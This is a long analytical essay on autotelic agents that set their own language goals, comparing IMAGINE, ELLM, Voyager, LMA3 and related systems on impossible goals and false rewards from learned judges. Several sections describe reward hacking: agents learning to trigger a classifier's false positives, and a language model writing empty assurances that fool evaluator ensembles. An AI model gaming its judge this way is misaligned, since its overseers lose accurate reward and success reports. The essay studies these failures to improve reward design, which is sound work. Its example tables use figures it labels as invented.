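The attempt is sensible, but the count doesn't measure whether it is useful, because it goes up whenever an agent brings water to a sofa, whether or not the agent learns anything. An earlier version of the paper also counted bringing food to plants, so an agent that learned to use water instead would have scored lower.

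A better test is whether agents that practise growing furniture get better at anything else. The standard variant practised this and the oracle variant did not, but they generalised about equally well, so the furniture goals had no visible benefit or harm. The lower-share result is less relevant because that variant added random strings of words and left the number of furniture goals unchanged. It suggests that an agent can have too many unachievable goals, but not whether trying to grow furniture is better or worse than other ways of wasting an episode.

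A child who feeds a doll will also eventually work out that dolls don't eat. The IMAGINE agent cannot conclude that a goal is impossible, because it picks imagined goals at random, regardless of past results, and removes one from the set only when the partner describes it. It is therefore as likely to choose "grow red lamp" at the end of training as it was after the first few thousand episodes.

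## Filtering imagined goals by learning progress or classifier agreement

Colas and colleagues suggested two ways for IMAGINE to choose among its imagined goals instead of picking them at random, but tested neither. One keeps the goals on which several reward classifiers agree. The other favours goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. Both filters depend on classifiers trained only on labels for described goals, so errors in those classifiers may lead the filters to keep goals they should reject.

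### Agreement between classifiers

A classifier can work out a meaningful new goal from related goals it knows, so separately trained classifiers should interpret it in the same way. Nonsense gives them less to go on, and their outputs may diverge. The filter would work like this:

1. Train several reward classifiers on the same descriptions, each from different random starting weights.
2. For each imagined goal, run all of them on the same stored trajectories.
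3. Measure how often their outputs match.
4. Let the agent practise only the goals with enough agreement.

Colas and colleagues did not specify how to measure agreement, and the choice matters because most goals are unmet in most states. Here are invented results for two classifiers on 1,000 states. "Overlap" is the number of states that both classifiers mark as successes, divided by the number that at least one marks as a success.

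| Goal | Both output 1 | Only one outputs 1 | Matching outputs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow any cactus" | 50 | 10 | 99% | 83% |
| "Grow red lamp", both correct | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| "Grasp red blue thing", one accepts red, the other blue | 0 | 120 | 88% | 0% |
| "Grasp red blue thing", both accept red | 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

How often two classifiers' outputs match is a poor guide to which goals to keep. The two classifiers in the third row never agree on a success, yet their outputs match on 88% of states. The lamp goal is impossible, and both classifiers correctly reject it in every state. This gives it a perfect score, so the filter would keep it. The agent would get no false rewards for this goal, but it would still waste episodes on it.

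Overlap does better on the third row but is undefined for the lamp. Dropping every goal that no classifier ever marks as achieved would remove the lamp, but it would also remove "grow any cactus" if no stored trajectory contained a grown cactus.

Neither measure detects the case in the last row. The described goals never combine two colours, so every member of the ensemble lacks the same negative examples. The members also share an architecture, which could lead them to make the same error. For example, every copy of the LSTM might give more weight to the later colour.

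Adding more classifiers doesn't solve this. Each classifier k's score is the correct score plus a shared error c and an individual error e_k, so the difference between two classifiers' scores is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't include c. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges in general, whose disagreement gives information about their individual errors but none about the error they share. Averaging the scores doesn't remove c either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training converges on the policy that suits the biased average.

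How much of their error the classifiers share is an empirical question, but there is some reason to hope they will disagree where it matters. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models for language models can perform alike on familiar data and still give very different rewards on unfamiliar data, which is the kind of disagreement the filter relies on. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately also generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training. IMAGINE's classifiers would all start from scratch, which is closer to separate pretraining. But some exploits survived even in the separately pretrained ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

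The filter could also throw out good goals. The wide spread in the modular classifier's F1 on test goals (± 0.22) suggests that separately trained copies disagree about possible goals too. I expect the filter to be most useful on ill-formed sentences such as "go left right", where the training data don't determine the answer, and most harmful on goals about plants.

### What agreement achieved with learned judges

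The closest test of agreement on generated language goals is *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent to operate a desktop computer. GPT-4o generated the tasks, and a vision-language model judged success from screenshots. The program queried this judge four times per trajectory and gave a reward only if all four answers were "success".

Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of trajectories by hand to check the judge. Requiring a unanimous vote raised precision from 53.7% to 61.5% and lowered recall from 61.7% to 51.1%. The vote therefore cut false positives by about 40%, from about 53 to 32 per 100 real successes in the sample, and true positives by 17%. Agents trained with the vote succeeded on 27.2% of test tasks, against 25.6% without it, a small gain for which the paper does not report the spread across runs.

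Even after the vote, nearly four in ten rewarded trajectories were failures. The vote is a weak kind of ensemble because all four votes come from one network and differ only through random sampling. It also filters individual judgements, whereas Colas and colleagues wanted to filter whole goals. The precision figures don't separate possible tasks from impossible ones.

Judges from different developers can share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school maths problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With a single evaluator, accuracy passed 90%, but it collapsed in much longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one.

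Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four evaluators: the model itself and three others, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. The experiment used maths answers rather than environment goals, and averaging is more lenient than requiring unanimity, but the result is still a reason not to rely on agreement measured only once, before training. Showing the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of problems worked much better, and accuracy fell only slightly, late in training.

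Rewarding a goal generator for agreement is also risky. In *KnowRL* (2025), a language model generates tasks and judges whether it can do them, and it is rewarded when its judgements agree. The model drifted towards tasks that were far too simple or too complex, with keywords that made agreement easy. The remedy included discarding tasks with those keywords and tasks with statistically unusual wording. A wording check might catch "go left right", but "grow red lamp" is fluent and could pass. IMAGINE avoids this problem because its word-swapping program isn't rewarded for agreement.

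### Learning progress with a faulty classifier

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a goal. A goal the agent has mastered shows none, and neither does one it always fails, so preferring goals with high progress should steer practice towards what the agent can currently learn. For imagined goals, the procedure would be:

1. After each attempt at a goal, record the classifier's output as a success or a failure.
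2. Compute the success rate over recent attempts and over earlier ones.
3. Take the absolute difference as the learning progress.
4. Choose goals with high progress more often, with some random choices so that neglected goals get another chance.

The absolute difference lets the agent return to goals it is forgetting. The invented figures below show success rates as measured by the classifier in four successive blocks of 100 attempts. The true success rate is zero in every row except the first.

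| Goal and classifier | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Progress between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow any cactus", accurate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 |
| "Grow red lamp", accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "Go left right", constant false positives | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "Go left right", agent learns to trigger false positives | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.35 |

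The learning-progress filter correctly drops the lamp goal. It also drops "go left right" when the false positive rate is constant, even though the classifier is wrong 30% of the time. It would also drop "grasp red blue thing" if the classifier treated it as "grasp red thing" and the agent could already do that, because the reported success rate would start near 1 and stay there.

In the last row, suppose the classifier outputs 1 at the left edge of the world and the agent gradually learns to go there. After the second block, a program that chose goals in proportion to progress would pick this one twice as often as the cactus. The preference ends once the agent triggers the false positive nearly every time, but by then the agent has already practiced the goal. If retraining later corrects the classifier's mistake, the reported rate falls from 0.95 towards 0. Because progress is measured as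 an absolute difference, this drop counts as progress, and the agent goes back to the goal.

Small samples also make a constant false-positive rate appear to change. In standard IMAGINE, each imagined goal got about 37 attempts in 10,000 episodes. Between blocks of that size, a fixed rate of 30% would produce an apparent change of about 0.085 on average, close to the cactus's first 0.10. The lamp shows no such noise when it is judged correctly, because every attempt fails.

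Choosing targets this way would not change hindsight relabelling. A dropped goal could still enter training as one of the 40 hindsight candidates, so the filter would also have to remove it from that list.

### MAGELLAN and other tests with exact failures

Measuring progress separately for each goal takes many attempts, which is impractical when there are thousands of goals. MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven and colleagues, predicts progress instead. The agent is a language model that acts in Little-Zoo, the text world of plants and animals described earlier. A success predictor learns from past goals and their outcomes to estimate the agent's chance of success on any instruction in any starting scene. MAGELLAN keeps older copies of this predictor and calculates learning progress as the difference between the current estimate and an older one.

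The predictor works from the language of the goals, so a few failures at growing a desk can lower its estimate for growing a bookshelf. It has many failures to learn from in Little-Zoo, where about 92% of all combinations of instruction and scene are impossible. The experiments used a goal set in which 80% were impossible.

The baselines measured progress from recorded outcomes, either for each goal or within expert-defined groups of goals. Gaven and colleagues found that only MAGELLAN enabled the agent to fully master a large goal space that changed during training.

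The experiment shows that learning progress can steer an agent past a large majority of impossible goals. It doesn't test robustness to false positives, because Little-Zoo's own success function supplied the rewards. If an agent with a learned judge began to trigger false successes at growing one desk, the predictor could also predict progress on other furniture and lead the agent to practise growing it.

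*HERAKLES* (2025) adapts MAGELLAN to episodes with several goals. To help the predictor generalise, its program stores each outcome up to six times, paired with different states from the trajectory. A false success would be copied in the same way.

An earlier experiment had a more severe version of the same limitation. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They mixed 105 ordinary tasks with 1,023 "extremely challenging" ones, for which they fixed the success rate at 0, so false positives on those tasks were impossible. Agents that picked tasks at random learned to succeed at least 20% of the time on 4 tasks, while agents guided by learning progress reached that level on 55.

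The learning-progress measure in OMNI also magnifies changes at low success rates, to help the agent notice the first signs of success on a hard task. With an imperfect classifier, it would magnify a rise in false successes from 0 to 5% just as much.

*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* combines learning progress with reward functions that a language model writes as code. The code can check a state exactly and still test for the wrong condition, so the success rates are reliable only if the condition matches the goal.

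### A success-rate filter with a learned judge

ZeroGUI uses a related filter, based on the current success rate according to a learned judge rather than on the change in that rate. The agent attempts each task 64 times, and the program discards the task if the judge marks every attempt a success or every attempt a failure. Yang and colleagues don't report results without this filter.

The filter discards a task if the judge outputs 0 for every attempt or 1 for every attempt. A single false positive among the 64 attempts is therefore enough to keep an impossible task. If the judge's errors were independent, 47% of impossible tasks would pass the filter when it wrongly accepted 1% of failures, and 96% would pass when it wrongly accepted 5%.

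The training method then amplifies rare successes. It subtracts the average reward of the 64 attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the 64 rewards. A success gets a weight of 1 when half of the attempts succeed, but about 7.9 when it is the only success, whether or not it is real.

A success rate cannot show whether the successes are genuine, so it makes sense to check that separately. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that train on generated tasks, treats validity and learnability as different tests. Two systems it covers, OMNI-EPIC and SimWorld Studio, use executable checks and a model judge to decide whether a task is valid, and success rates only to decide whether the agent can learn it.

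## Impossible goals proposed by language models in Minecraft-like games

IMAGINE composes goals without information about which things can grow, so more than half of its imagined goals are unachievable. A language model is trained on a lot of text about things such as lamps and lions, so it should propose fewer unachievable goals. Two systems from 2023 used language models to set goals in Minecraft-like games. The models still proposed some impossible goals, but neither system relied on a reward classifier trained on labelled examples to judge them.

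### How ELLM rewards a suggested goal

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used the ELLM method to train agents in Crafter, the two-dimensional game also used in OMNI. Crafter normally has an all-purpose "do" action that attacks a zombie or drinks water, depending on what the agent is facing. The paper replaced it with verb-noun pairs, for a total of 260 actions, so the agent could also try impossible actions such as "drink skeleton".

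At each step, ELLM works like this:

1. A program describes in words what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt.
2. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, receives this description with a list of verbs and two worked examples, and suggests goals such as "chop tree".
3. The program drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes the action, for example as "eat cow".
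5. SentenceBERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors, encodes the caption and the suggested goals. The agent earns a reward if the caption is close enough to any of the goals.

The measure of closeness between a caption c and a goal g is the cosine similarity of their vectors, E(c) and E(g):

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The cosine similarity between two sentence vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common. The reward is the highest similarity between the caption and any suggested goal if that exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. The released code uses this version with T = 0.99, so the caption and the goal need almost the same wording to earn a reward.

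### Suggested goals and rewarded goals

Du and colleagues sorted the goals into four groups and reported each group's share of the suggestions and of the rewarded goals.

| Group | Examples | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "chop tree", "attack skeleton" | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | "mine stone" without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | "mine grass", "make diamond" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
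| Impossible under the game's rules | "make path", "place lava" | 5.0% | 0% |

These figures are shares, so the 32.4% is the fraction of rewarded goals that went against common sense, not the fraction of attempts at such goals that earned a reward. The shares also seem to count repeats. Only 15 of Codex's 51 different suggestions (29%) were good, so the good ones must have come up more often than the rest. Of the 21 different goals that earned a reward, 10 were good.

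The 0% for impossible goals depends on which goals Du and colleagues counted as impossible. The captioner's vocabulary covers only the agent's own actions, and the nouns in those actions do not include "path", "lava" or plain "wood". The paper's three examples of impossible suggestions, "make path", "place lava" and "make wood", therefore cannot appear as captions. Making a diamond is also impossible in Crafter, where diamonds must be mined. But "make" and "diamond" are both in the action vocabulary, so "make diamond" can appear as a caption, and it belongs to a group of goals that did earn rewards.

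The agent can earn these rewards because ELLM counts an action as a success if the agent attempts it in front of the right object, even if nothing happens. In an example from Du and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for "mine stone" without the pickaxe it needs. If "mine stone" means obtaining stone, that is a false success. "Mine grass" is less clear, since the agent does perform the named action. At most 33.5% of the rewarded goals are false successes, if every goal in the two middle groups is counted as unachieved.

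Goals that go against common sense make up twice as large a share of the rewards as they do of the suggestions. This is probably because many of them are easy. The agent only has to find some grass and try to mine it, while many good goals require materials or tools.

### What the nonsense rewards cost

Two of the comparison agents give some idea of how much rewarding every kind of nonsensical goal hurts performance. An "oracle" agent earned rewards only for sensible goals that suited the current scene, and unlocked about 9 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. A "novelty" agent earned rewards for any goal the action vocabulary could express, including "drink tree", and unlocked fewer than 3. Both could collect each reward only once per episode.

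ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements. Their nonsense rewards may explain part of the gap between them and the oracle, but Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which an agent needs before it can mine stone.

Suggestions that earned no reward seem to have done little harm. Du and colleagues tried a second prompt with a single example and a longer list of instructions, including one not to suggest impossible actions. Impossible goals rose from 5.0% to 24.5% of the suggestions, and good ones fell to 34.1%. None of the impossible goals earned a reward, and the agents explored about as well as before. An IMAGINE agent loses a whole episode to an impossible target, but an ELLM agent can earn a reward for any of several current suggestions, so an impossible one does little harm unless it takes the place of a useful one.

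(The second prompt also raised the share of rewarded goals that went against common sense to 54.8%. That exploration held up anyway suggests that these rewards were less harmful than the novelty agent's result implies, perhaps because they covered fewer kinds of nonsense.)

### Why the captions protect against impossible goals

ELLM checks whether a suggested goal resembles a description of something the agent did, whereas IMAGINE's classifier can output 1 for any sentence. In ELLM, an impossible goal can therefore earn a reward only if it closely resembles the description of a real event.

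The threshold T sets how close the match must be. Suppose the suggestion "place lava" and the caption "place stone" have a similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure). If the agent places stone when the suggestion was lava, it gets no reward with T = 0.99 but a reward of 0.7 with T = 0.5.

Du and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 in one experiment, where they replaced the hard-coded captions with those of a trained network. The network learned from 847 human labels and 900 synthetic ones, and it produced full sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood". Such a sentence never exactly matches a two-word goal, so a threshold of 0.99 would have rejected almost everything.

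They then checked which rewards each real achievement would trigger, using between 27 and 100 recorded cases per achievement. The false negative rate averaged 11%. They call the false positives "significant" but give no average. Many of these occurred between goals that share a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". For example, an agent that chopped a tree would probably also get the reward for "chop grass".

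The test included only real achievements. "Make wood" shares a word with several of them, so the version with the trained captioner might well have rewarded it, but Du and colleagues did not repeat their breakdown of rewarded goals for that version. Its agents explored less well than before, though still fairly well. The captions were also somewhat protected from error, because the program used them only after checking that the agent had attempted the action in front of the right object.

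### Goals without a caption

The protection also restricts which goals the agent can be rewarded for. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent whose language model also judges success. Colas and colleagues point out that ELLM's reward "fundamentally limits" the agent to goals that its captioner can describe. Whoever builds the captioner has to know in advance roughly what the agent might achieve. They add that ELLM only handles goals whose completion is visible in a single state, which rules out goals such as doing one thing and then another.

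ELLM gives no reward for a possible goal if the captioner cannot describe it, just as it gives none for the impossible goal "place lava". For example, chopping grass yields a sapling, and the human labellers described the sapling instead of the chopping. The trained captioner's captions were therefore never close enough to "chop grass" to earn a reward, and the false negative rate for that goal was 100%.

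### Voyager's copper sword

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write programs that play Minecraft itself. One call to GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the agent's situation and its lists of completed and failed tasks. Another call writes a program for the task, and the game runs it. A third call, the critic, takes a text description of the resulting situation and outputs success or failure, with advice if the task failed. Voyager stores successful programs in a library for reuse in later tasks. After four unsuccessful rounds, it adds the task to the failed list and moves on.

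Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 "occasionally proposes unachievable tasks", such as crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. They also write that Voyager's critic occasionally fails, but they give no rate for either problem. Their only example of a critic failure is a false negative, in which the critic did not recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. When they removed the critic, the number of different items the agent obtained fell by 73%. This result shows that Voyager needs some check, but it does not measure how often the check is wrong.

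A false success at crafting a copper sword seems unlikely because a program that tries to craft a nonexistent item triggers an error, as happened when GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe". The critic also sees an exact inventory from the game, which can't include a copper sword.

The critic could still accept a substitute. Its prompt has to allow some leniency, because game items often have different names from the things a task mentions. In one example in the prompt, raw iron counts as proof that the agent mined iron ore, and in another, oak and spruce logs count as wood. After the acacia error, GPT-4 rewrote its program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks, and a lenient critic might accept that as an acacia axe.

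The critic could also wrongly report success on possible tasks, because its prompt includes the agent's final inventory but not the one from before the attempt. Logs that the agent already had could be counted as newly mined.

In Voyager, a false success would put a faulty program in the library, where later programs could build on it, and add the task to the completed list. It could not gradually pull a policy towards behaviour that the critic wrongly accepts, because Voyager does not retrain GPT-4. As with ZeroGUI's repeated attempts, each round is another chance for the critic to accept an impossible task. If the critic wrongly accepted 5% of failures, with independent errors, about 19% of impossible tasks would pass within four rounds. An impossible task that the critic correctly rejects each time uses four rounds, or 2.5% of the 160 in the main experiments.

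Voyager also excludes many possible goals, much as ELLM's captions do. Its prompt for proposing tasks tells GPT-4 not to suggest placing, building, planting or trading, because the critic receives only text and could not confirm the results.

*VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds images to the system so that it can take on building tasks, describes the original critic as catching errors like the copper sword. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues mention the sword only as a bad proposal and do not say how the critic judged it.

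### Whether later systems counted the same things

Codex and GPT-4 are old models, so their rates of impossible proposals are a poor guide to those of current models. Later work has partly updated the counts of impossible proposals, but has done less to update the counts of rewards given for them.

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest successor to ELLM's breakdown of goals. Its system, DLLM, also has a language model suggest goals and uses sentence similarity to reward them. Its category for goals that are not feasible in any situation matches "impossible goal" as used here, and includes "make path".

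| Environment | Model | Suggested goals that are never feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | GPT-3.5 | 8.26% |
| Crafter | GPT-4 | 10.78% |
| HomeGrid, a simulated household | GPT-4 | 3.45% to 5.63% |
| Minecraft | GPT-4 | 0.53% |

About 27 of the 5,120 Minecraft goals that people labelled by hand were impossible. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data contain a lot of text about Minecraft, which may be why the rate is so much lower than in Crafter. In Crafter, GPT-4 proposed more impossible goals than GPT-3.5, but also more than twice as many goals that were new and achievable. The agents it guided did at least as well as those guided by GPT-3.5.

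These figures cover only the suggested goals, not the rewards. Liu and colleagues tested which rewards were triggered by real achievements, but only in HomeGrid, and that test cannot show whether an impossible goal earns a reward.

Impossible goals are a bigger concern for DLLM than for ELLM because DLLM's agent practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each action. The network also predicts a caption vector for each imagined step, and the agent earns a reward if that vector is close enough to a goal. A predicted caption may describe something that could not happen, so DLLM is less protected than ELLM against rewarding impossible goals. Liu and colleagues use a similarity threshold to prevent misleading rewards, but they acknowledge that unreasonable goals may still lead the agent into mistaken attempts that take time to correct.

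Another approach is to let the agent act first and then describe what it did. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, argue that a language model cannot tell which tasks are feasible before it has interacted with the environment. In their Crafter experiments, GPT-4o explored without a goal and then wrote instructions to fit what it had done, and a smaller model learned from the results. Two small models learned 11 and 12 of the 22 skills this way, compared with 10 and 11 when GPT-4o proposed the tasks first. The gain is small, and the number of skills learned does not measure how many of the proposed tasks were impossible. Errors can also arise when the behavior is described afterwards, because the description may credit the agent with something it did not do.

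In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a reusable program that generates goals. They reran ELLM as a baseline with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared the systems by the game's own achievements and rewards. Those metrics measure what an agent learned, but an agent can score well on them even if many of its rewards during training were false.

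Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional games, *SIMA 2* (2025), relies more on people. For one stage of training, people explored the games and suggested tasks, and the developers kept only those that a person could complete within a time limit. This removes impossible goals before they reach the agent. People also watched recordings of play and judged whether the player had succeeded, and the developers used these judgements to calibrate their reward models. Such judgements could also be used to measure the false positive rate directly, provided the recordings include attempts at impossible tasks.

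## LMA3: a language model that sets, relabels and judges goals

ELLM and Voyager use a language model to propose goals, but both tie success to records from the game. LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), which Colas and colleagues built in 2023, uses a single language model, an early version of ChatGPT, to compose the goals, describe what the agent achieved and judge whether it succeeded. Colas and colleagues also compared a sample of these judgements with human labels, so LMA3 has a measured false positive rate, which IMAGINE lacks.

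### A kitchen made of text

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It reads a description of what happened and picks its next command. Of the game's 143 commands, 30 to 50 are available at any moment. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts from the same state, and the same commands always have the same effects.

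The agent's policy is a dictionary that pairs each goal description with a sequence of actions. The agent pursues a goal by replaying its sequence, which works without a neural network because the world is so predictable. Colas and colleagues chose this crude method to limit the number of episodes, because calls to ChatGPT cost money.

They also argue that IMAGINE's word-swapping would add nothing in this kitchen, although they didn't test it there, because its new goals would either already be on their hand-written list of 69, like "pick up the parsley", or be meaningless, like "open the parsley". ChatGPT is unlikely to suggest opening parsley, but it could suggest an impossible goal that sounds more reasonable, such as "roast the parsley". The hand-written list includes cutting parsley but not cooking it, so roasting it is probably impossible in this game.

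### One episode

The agent starts with random actions. For the next 4,000 episodes it practises goals that ChatGPT has already credited it with, and only then does ChatGPT begin composing new ones. One of these was "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". An episode with this goal would go as follows:

1. ChatGPT receives the trajectory of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before. It composes the new goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list. Here there are four: picking up the apple, picking up the potato, and putting each of them in the cupboard.
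2. The agent looks up the stored actions for each part and performs them in order. One time in five, it cuts the sequence short at a random point near the end. It fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried.
3. ChatGPT receives the new trajectory and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. This is the hindsight relabelling step.
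4. In a separate call, ChatGPT receives the trajectory again with the composed goal, its four parts and the descriptions from step 3. It answers yes or no for each. For the descriptions this is a second check, which Colas and colleagues added because the first call might hallucinate.
5. For each description that passes, the agent stores its actions from the start of the episode up to the step of completion. If the dictionary already has a sequence for that description, the agent keeps the shorter one.

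The prompt for step 4 addresses impossible goals with two worked examples. One rejects "cook an omelet" because the game has no omelet, and the other rejects "do xx" because it makes no sense. IMAGINE's social partner never supplied labels of this kind. Two examples may not be enough for ChatGPT to judge "roast the parsley" correctly, though, because it has to work out from the trajectory what the game allows.

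### Four false positives in 44 failures

Colas and colleagues checked the judge on 100 trajectories. Humans labeled 56 of them as achieving the goal and 44 as failing.

| | ChatGPT answers yes | ChatGPT answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved (56) | 91% | 9% |
| Goal not achieved (44) | 9% | 91% |

Nine percent of 44 is about four false positives, and 9% of 56 is about five false negatives. With so few false positives, the 95% interval for their rate is wide, from roughly 4% to 21% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts), so the true rate could be less than half the reported one or more than double it.

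The sample also wasn't drawn to test impossible goals. At most 44 of the 100 trajectories could have involved one, and the real number is probably much lower. If it was ten, the judge could have wrongly accepted four of them or none, and the overall rate would still be 9%.

These experiments used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models would probably make fewer errors. The 9% error rate is still useful for working out how that many errors would affect an agent's rewards.

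### How many rewards are false

The share of rewards that are false matters more directly for learning than the false positive rate. In the human-labelled sample, about 4 of the 55 reported successes were false, or 7%. The share would be much higher for an agent that fails more often, even with the same false positive rate.

In this example, an agent makes 2,000 attempts, half of them at impossible goals, and its judge makes each kind of error 9% of the time. All the numbers except the error rates are invented.

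| | Agent succeeds at 50% of possible goals | Agent succeeds at 10% of possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for real successes | 455 | 91 |
| Rewards for failures at possible goals | 45 | 81 |
| Rewards for failures at impossible goals | 90 | 90 |
| Share of rewards that are false | 23% | 65% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but the weaker agent produces fewer real successes for it to recognise and more failures for it to misjudge. Removing the impossible goals would lower the false shares to 9% and 47%, so a weak agent would get many false rewards even if every goal were achievable.

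The 9% false positive rate is uncertain, so the shares calculated from it are too. With a rate of 4%, the share would be 12% in the first column and 46% in the second. With a rate of 21%, the shares would be 41% and 81%.

LMA3 probably does better than this example, because most of the goals it judges are descriptions of things ChatGPT has just listed as achieved, and most of those should be true. The example is closer to what happens with newly composed goals, which the agent may often fail to achieve.

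### Asking the same model twice

As with an ensemble of classifiers, the second check helps less if both calls make the same mistakes. If 20% of the first call's descriptions were false, and the judge, erring independently of the first call, accepted 9% of false descriptions and rejected 9% of true ones, only about 2% of the accepted descriptions would be false. If the judge instead accepted half of the false descriptions, because whatever misled the first call also misled the second, the figure would be 12%.

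Colas and colleagues don't report how many descriptions the second check rejected. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) provides a relevant comparison from web and tool-use tasks. For each failed trajectory, a language model proposed a goal that the trajectory did achieve, and human raters judged a sample of the goals the system accepted.

| Check on the proposed goal | Invalid goals, web tasks | Invalid goals, tool-use tasks |
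|---|---|---|
| No second check | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Second check by a different model | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The web figures come from samples of about 140 to 170 goals, so they represent roughly ten, six and four invalid goals. Differences that small could be due to chance, although the order is the same for both kinds of task. The first two rows also use different models, so it is hard to tell how much the same-model check contributed.

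LMA3 is closest to the middle row, though its two calls use different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), which should make their errors somewhat less alike.

### How a short false success can stay

Colas and colleagues did not study what happens to an error once it is in the dictionary, so what follows is inferred from the storage rule.

Suppose the agent needs at least five actions to slice the yellow potato and has stored a correct sequence. In a later episode it picks up the knife and the potato in three actions, and ChatGPT wrongly credits it with slicing. The three-action sequence is shorter, so it replaces the correct one, and the agent loses the skill. Slicing the potato again won't restore the skill, because only a sequence of fewer than three actions could replace the false one, and any real success takes at least five.

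The paper describes no rule for deleting an entry that later fails. Replaying the three actions always produces the same uncut potato, and the judge may well repeat its mistake because it runs at temperature 0. Its answer could still change, since each prompt contains a different list of goals.

Getting the step number wrong would be enough to cause this. A worked example in the relabelling prompt contains just such a slip. The player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the model answer gives step 84 for "cut a yellow potato". A sequence that stopped there would end with a whole potato. (The judge's prompt has the correct step for the same trajectory, so the effect depends on which call's number the program uses.)

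A false entry can also spoil goals that build on it. If ChatGPT composes a meal from "slice a yellow potato" and "fry the yellow potato", the agent will fry the potato whole. The damage is limited because entries depend on exact wording. "Cut the yellow potato into slices" would have its own sequence, which might be correct. LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct descriptions in 10,000 episodes, and many of them probably came up too rarely for the agent to overwrite their entries often.

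Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, used a similar rule in a text gridworld. After each attempt, GPT-4o wrote instructions for other goals the agent could have reached, and the program was designed to keep the shorter instructions for each goal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that very short early instructions could block better ones, but found this to be very rare because the model can decline to propose a goal. An agent following 40 of the instructions reached the goal 34 times, and only two of the six failures came from infeasible steps. But every goal was to pick up an object mentioned in the trajectory, which leaves much less room for error than LMA3's goals do.

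Written memories can also preserve mistakes. A judge's prompt reproduced in *AgentStream* (2026) includes the claim that a false success does more harm than a false failure, because memory carries it into later behaviour. This claim is an instruction to a model, not a finding. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues tested a related effect in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). They left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours, with no assigned task, so the agents chose their own activities. The agents observed the island only as text and kept notes between sessions.

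One agent noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was wrong, but the note was still there after 30 hours. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this claim, the agent built significantly taller towers. LMA3's dictionary would preserve the opposite kind of error, a mistaken belief that something works.

### Self-judged mastery and exact rules

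Colas and colleagues evaluated LMA3's skills in two ways. In one, they sampled 200 of the goals an agent had discovered, had the agent attempt them and used ChatGPT to judge the results. This works for any goal ChatGPT can interpret, including vague ones such as "waste food" that would be hard to write a rule for.

Having ChatGPT judge the agent's stored sequences again is a poor way to find false successes, because it has already accepted them once. If the sequence for slicing a potato leaves the potato whole, ChatGPT may accept it again and count the skill as mastered. The 9% false positive rate doesn't measure how often this happens, because the failures among these sequences are not a random sample of all failures, only ones that ChatGPT accepted the first time.

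The other evaluation used the 69 hand-written goals, each with an exact rule for success. Under these rules, the whole potato would not count as a success. Most versions of LMA3 reached a large fraction of the 69 goals, even though the agents had never seen the list.

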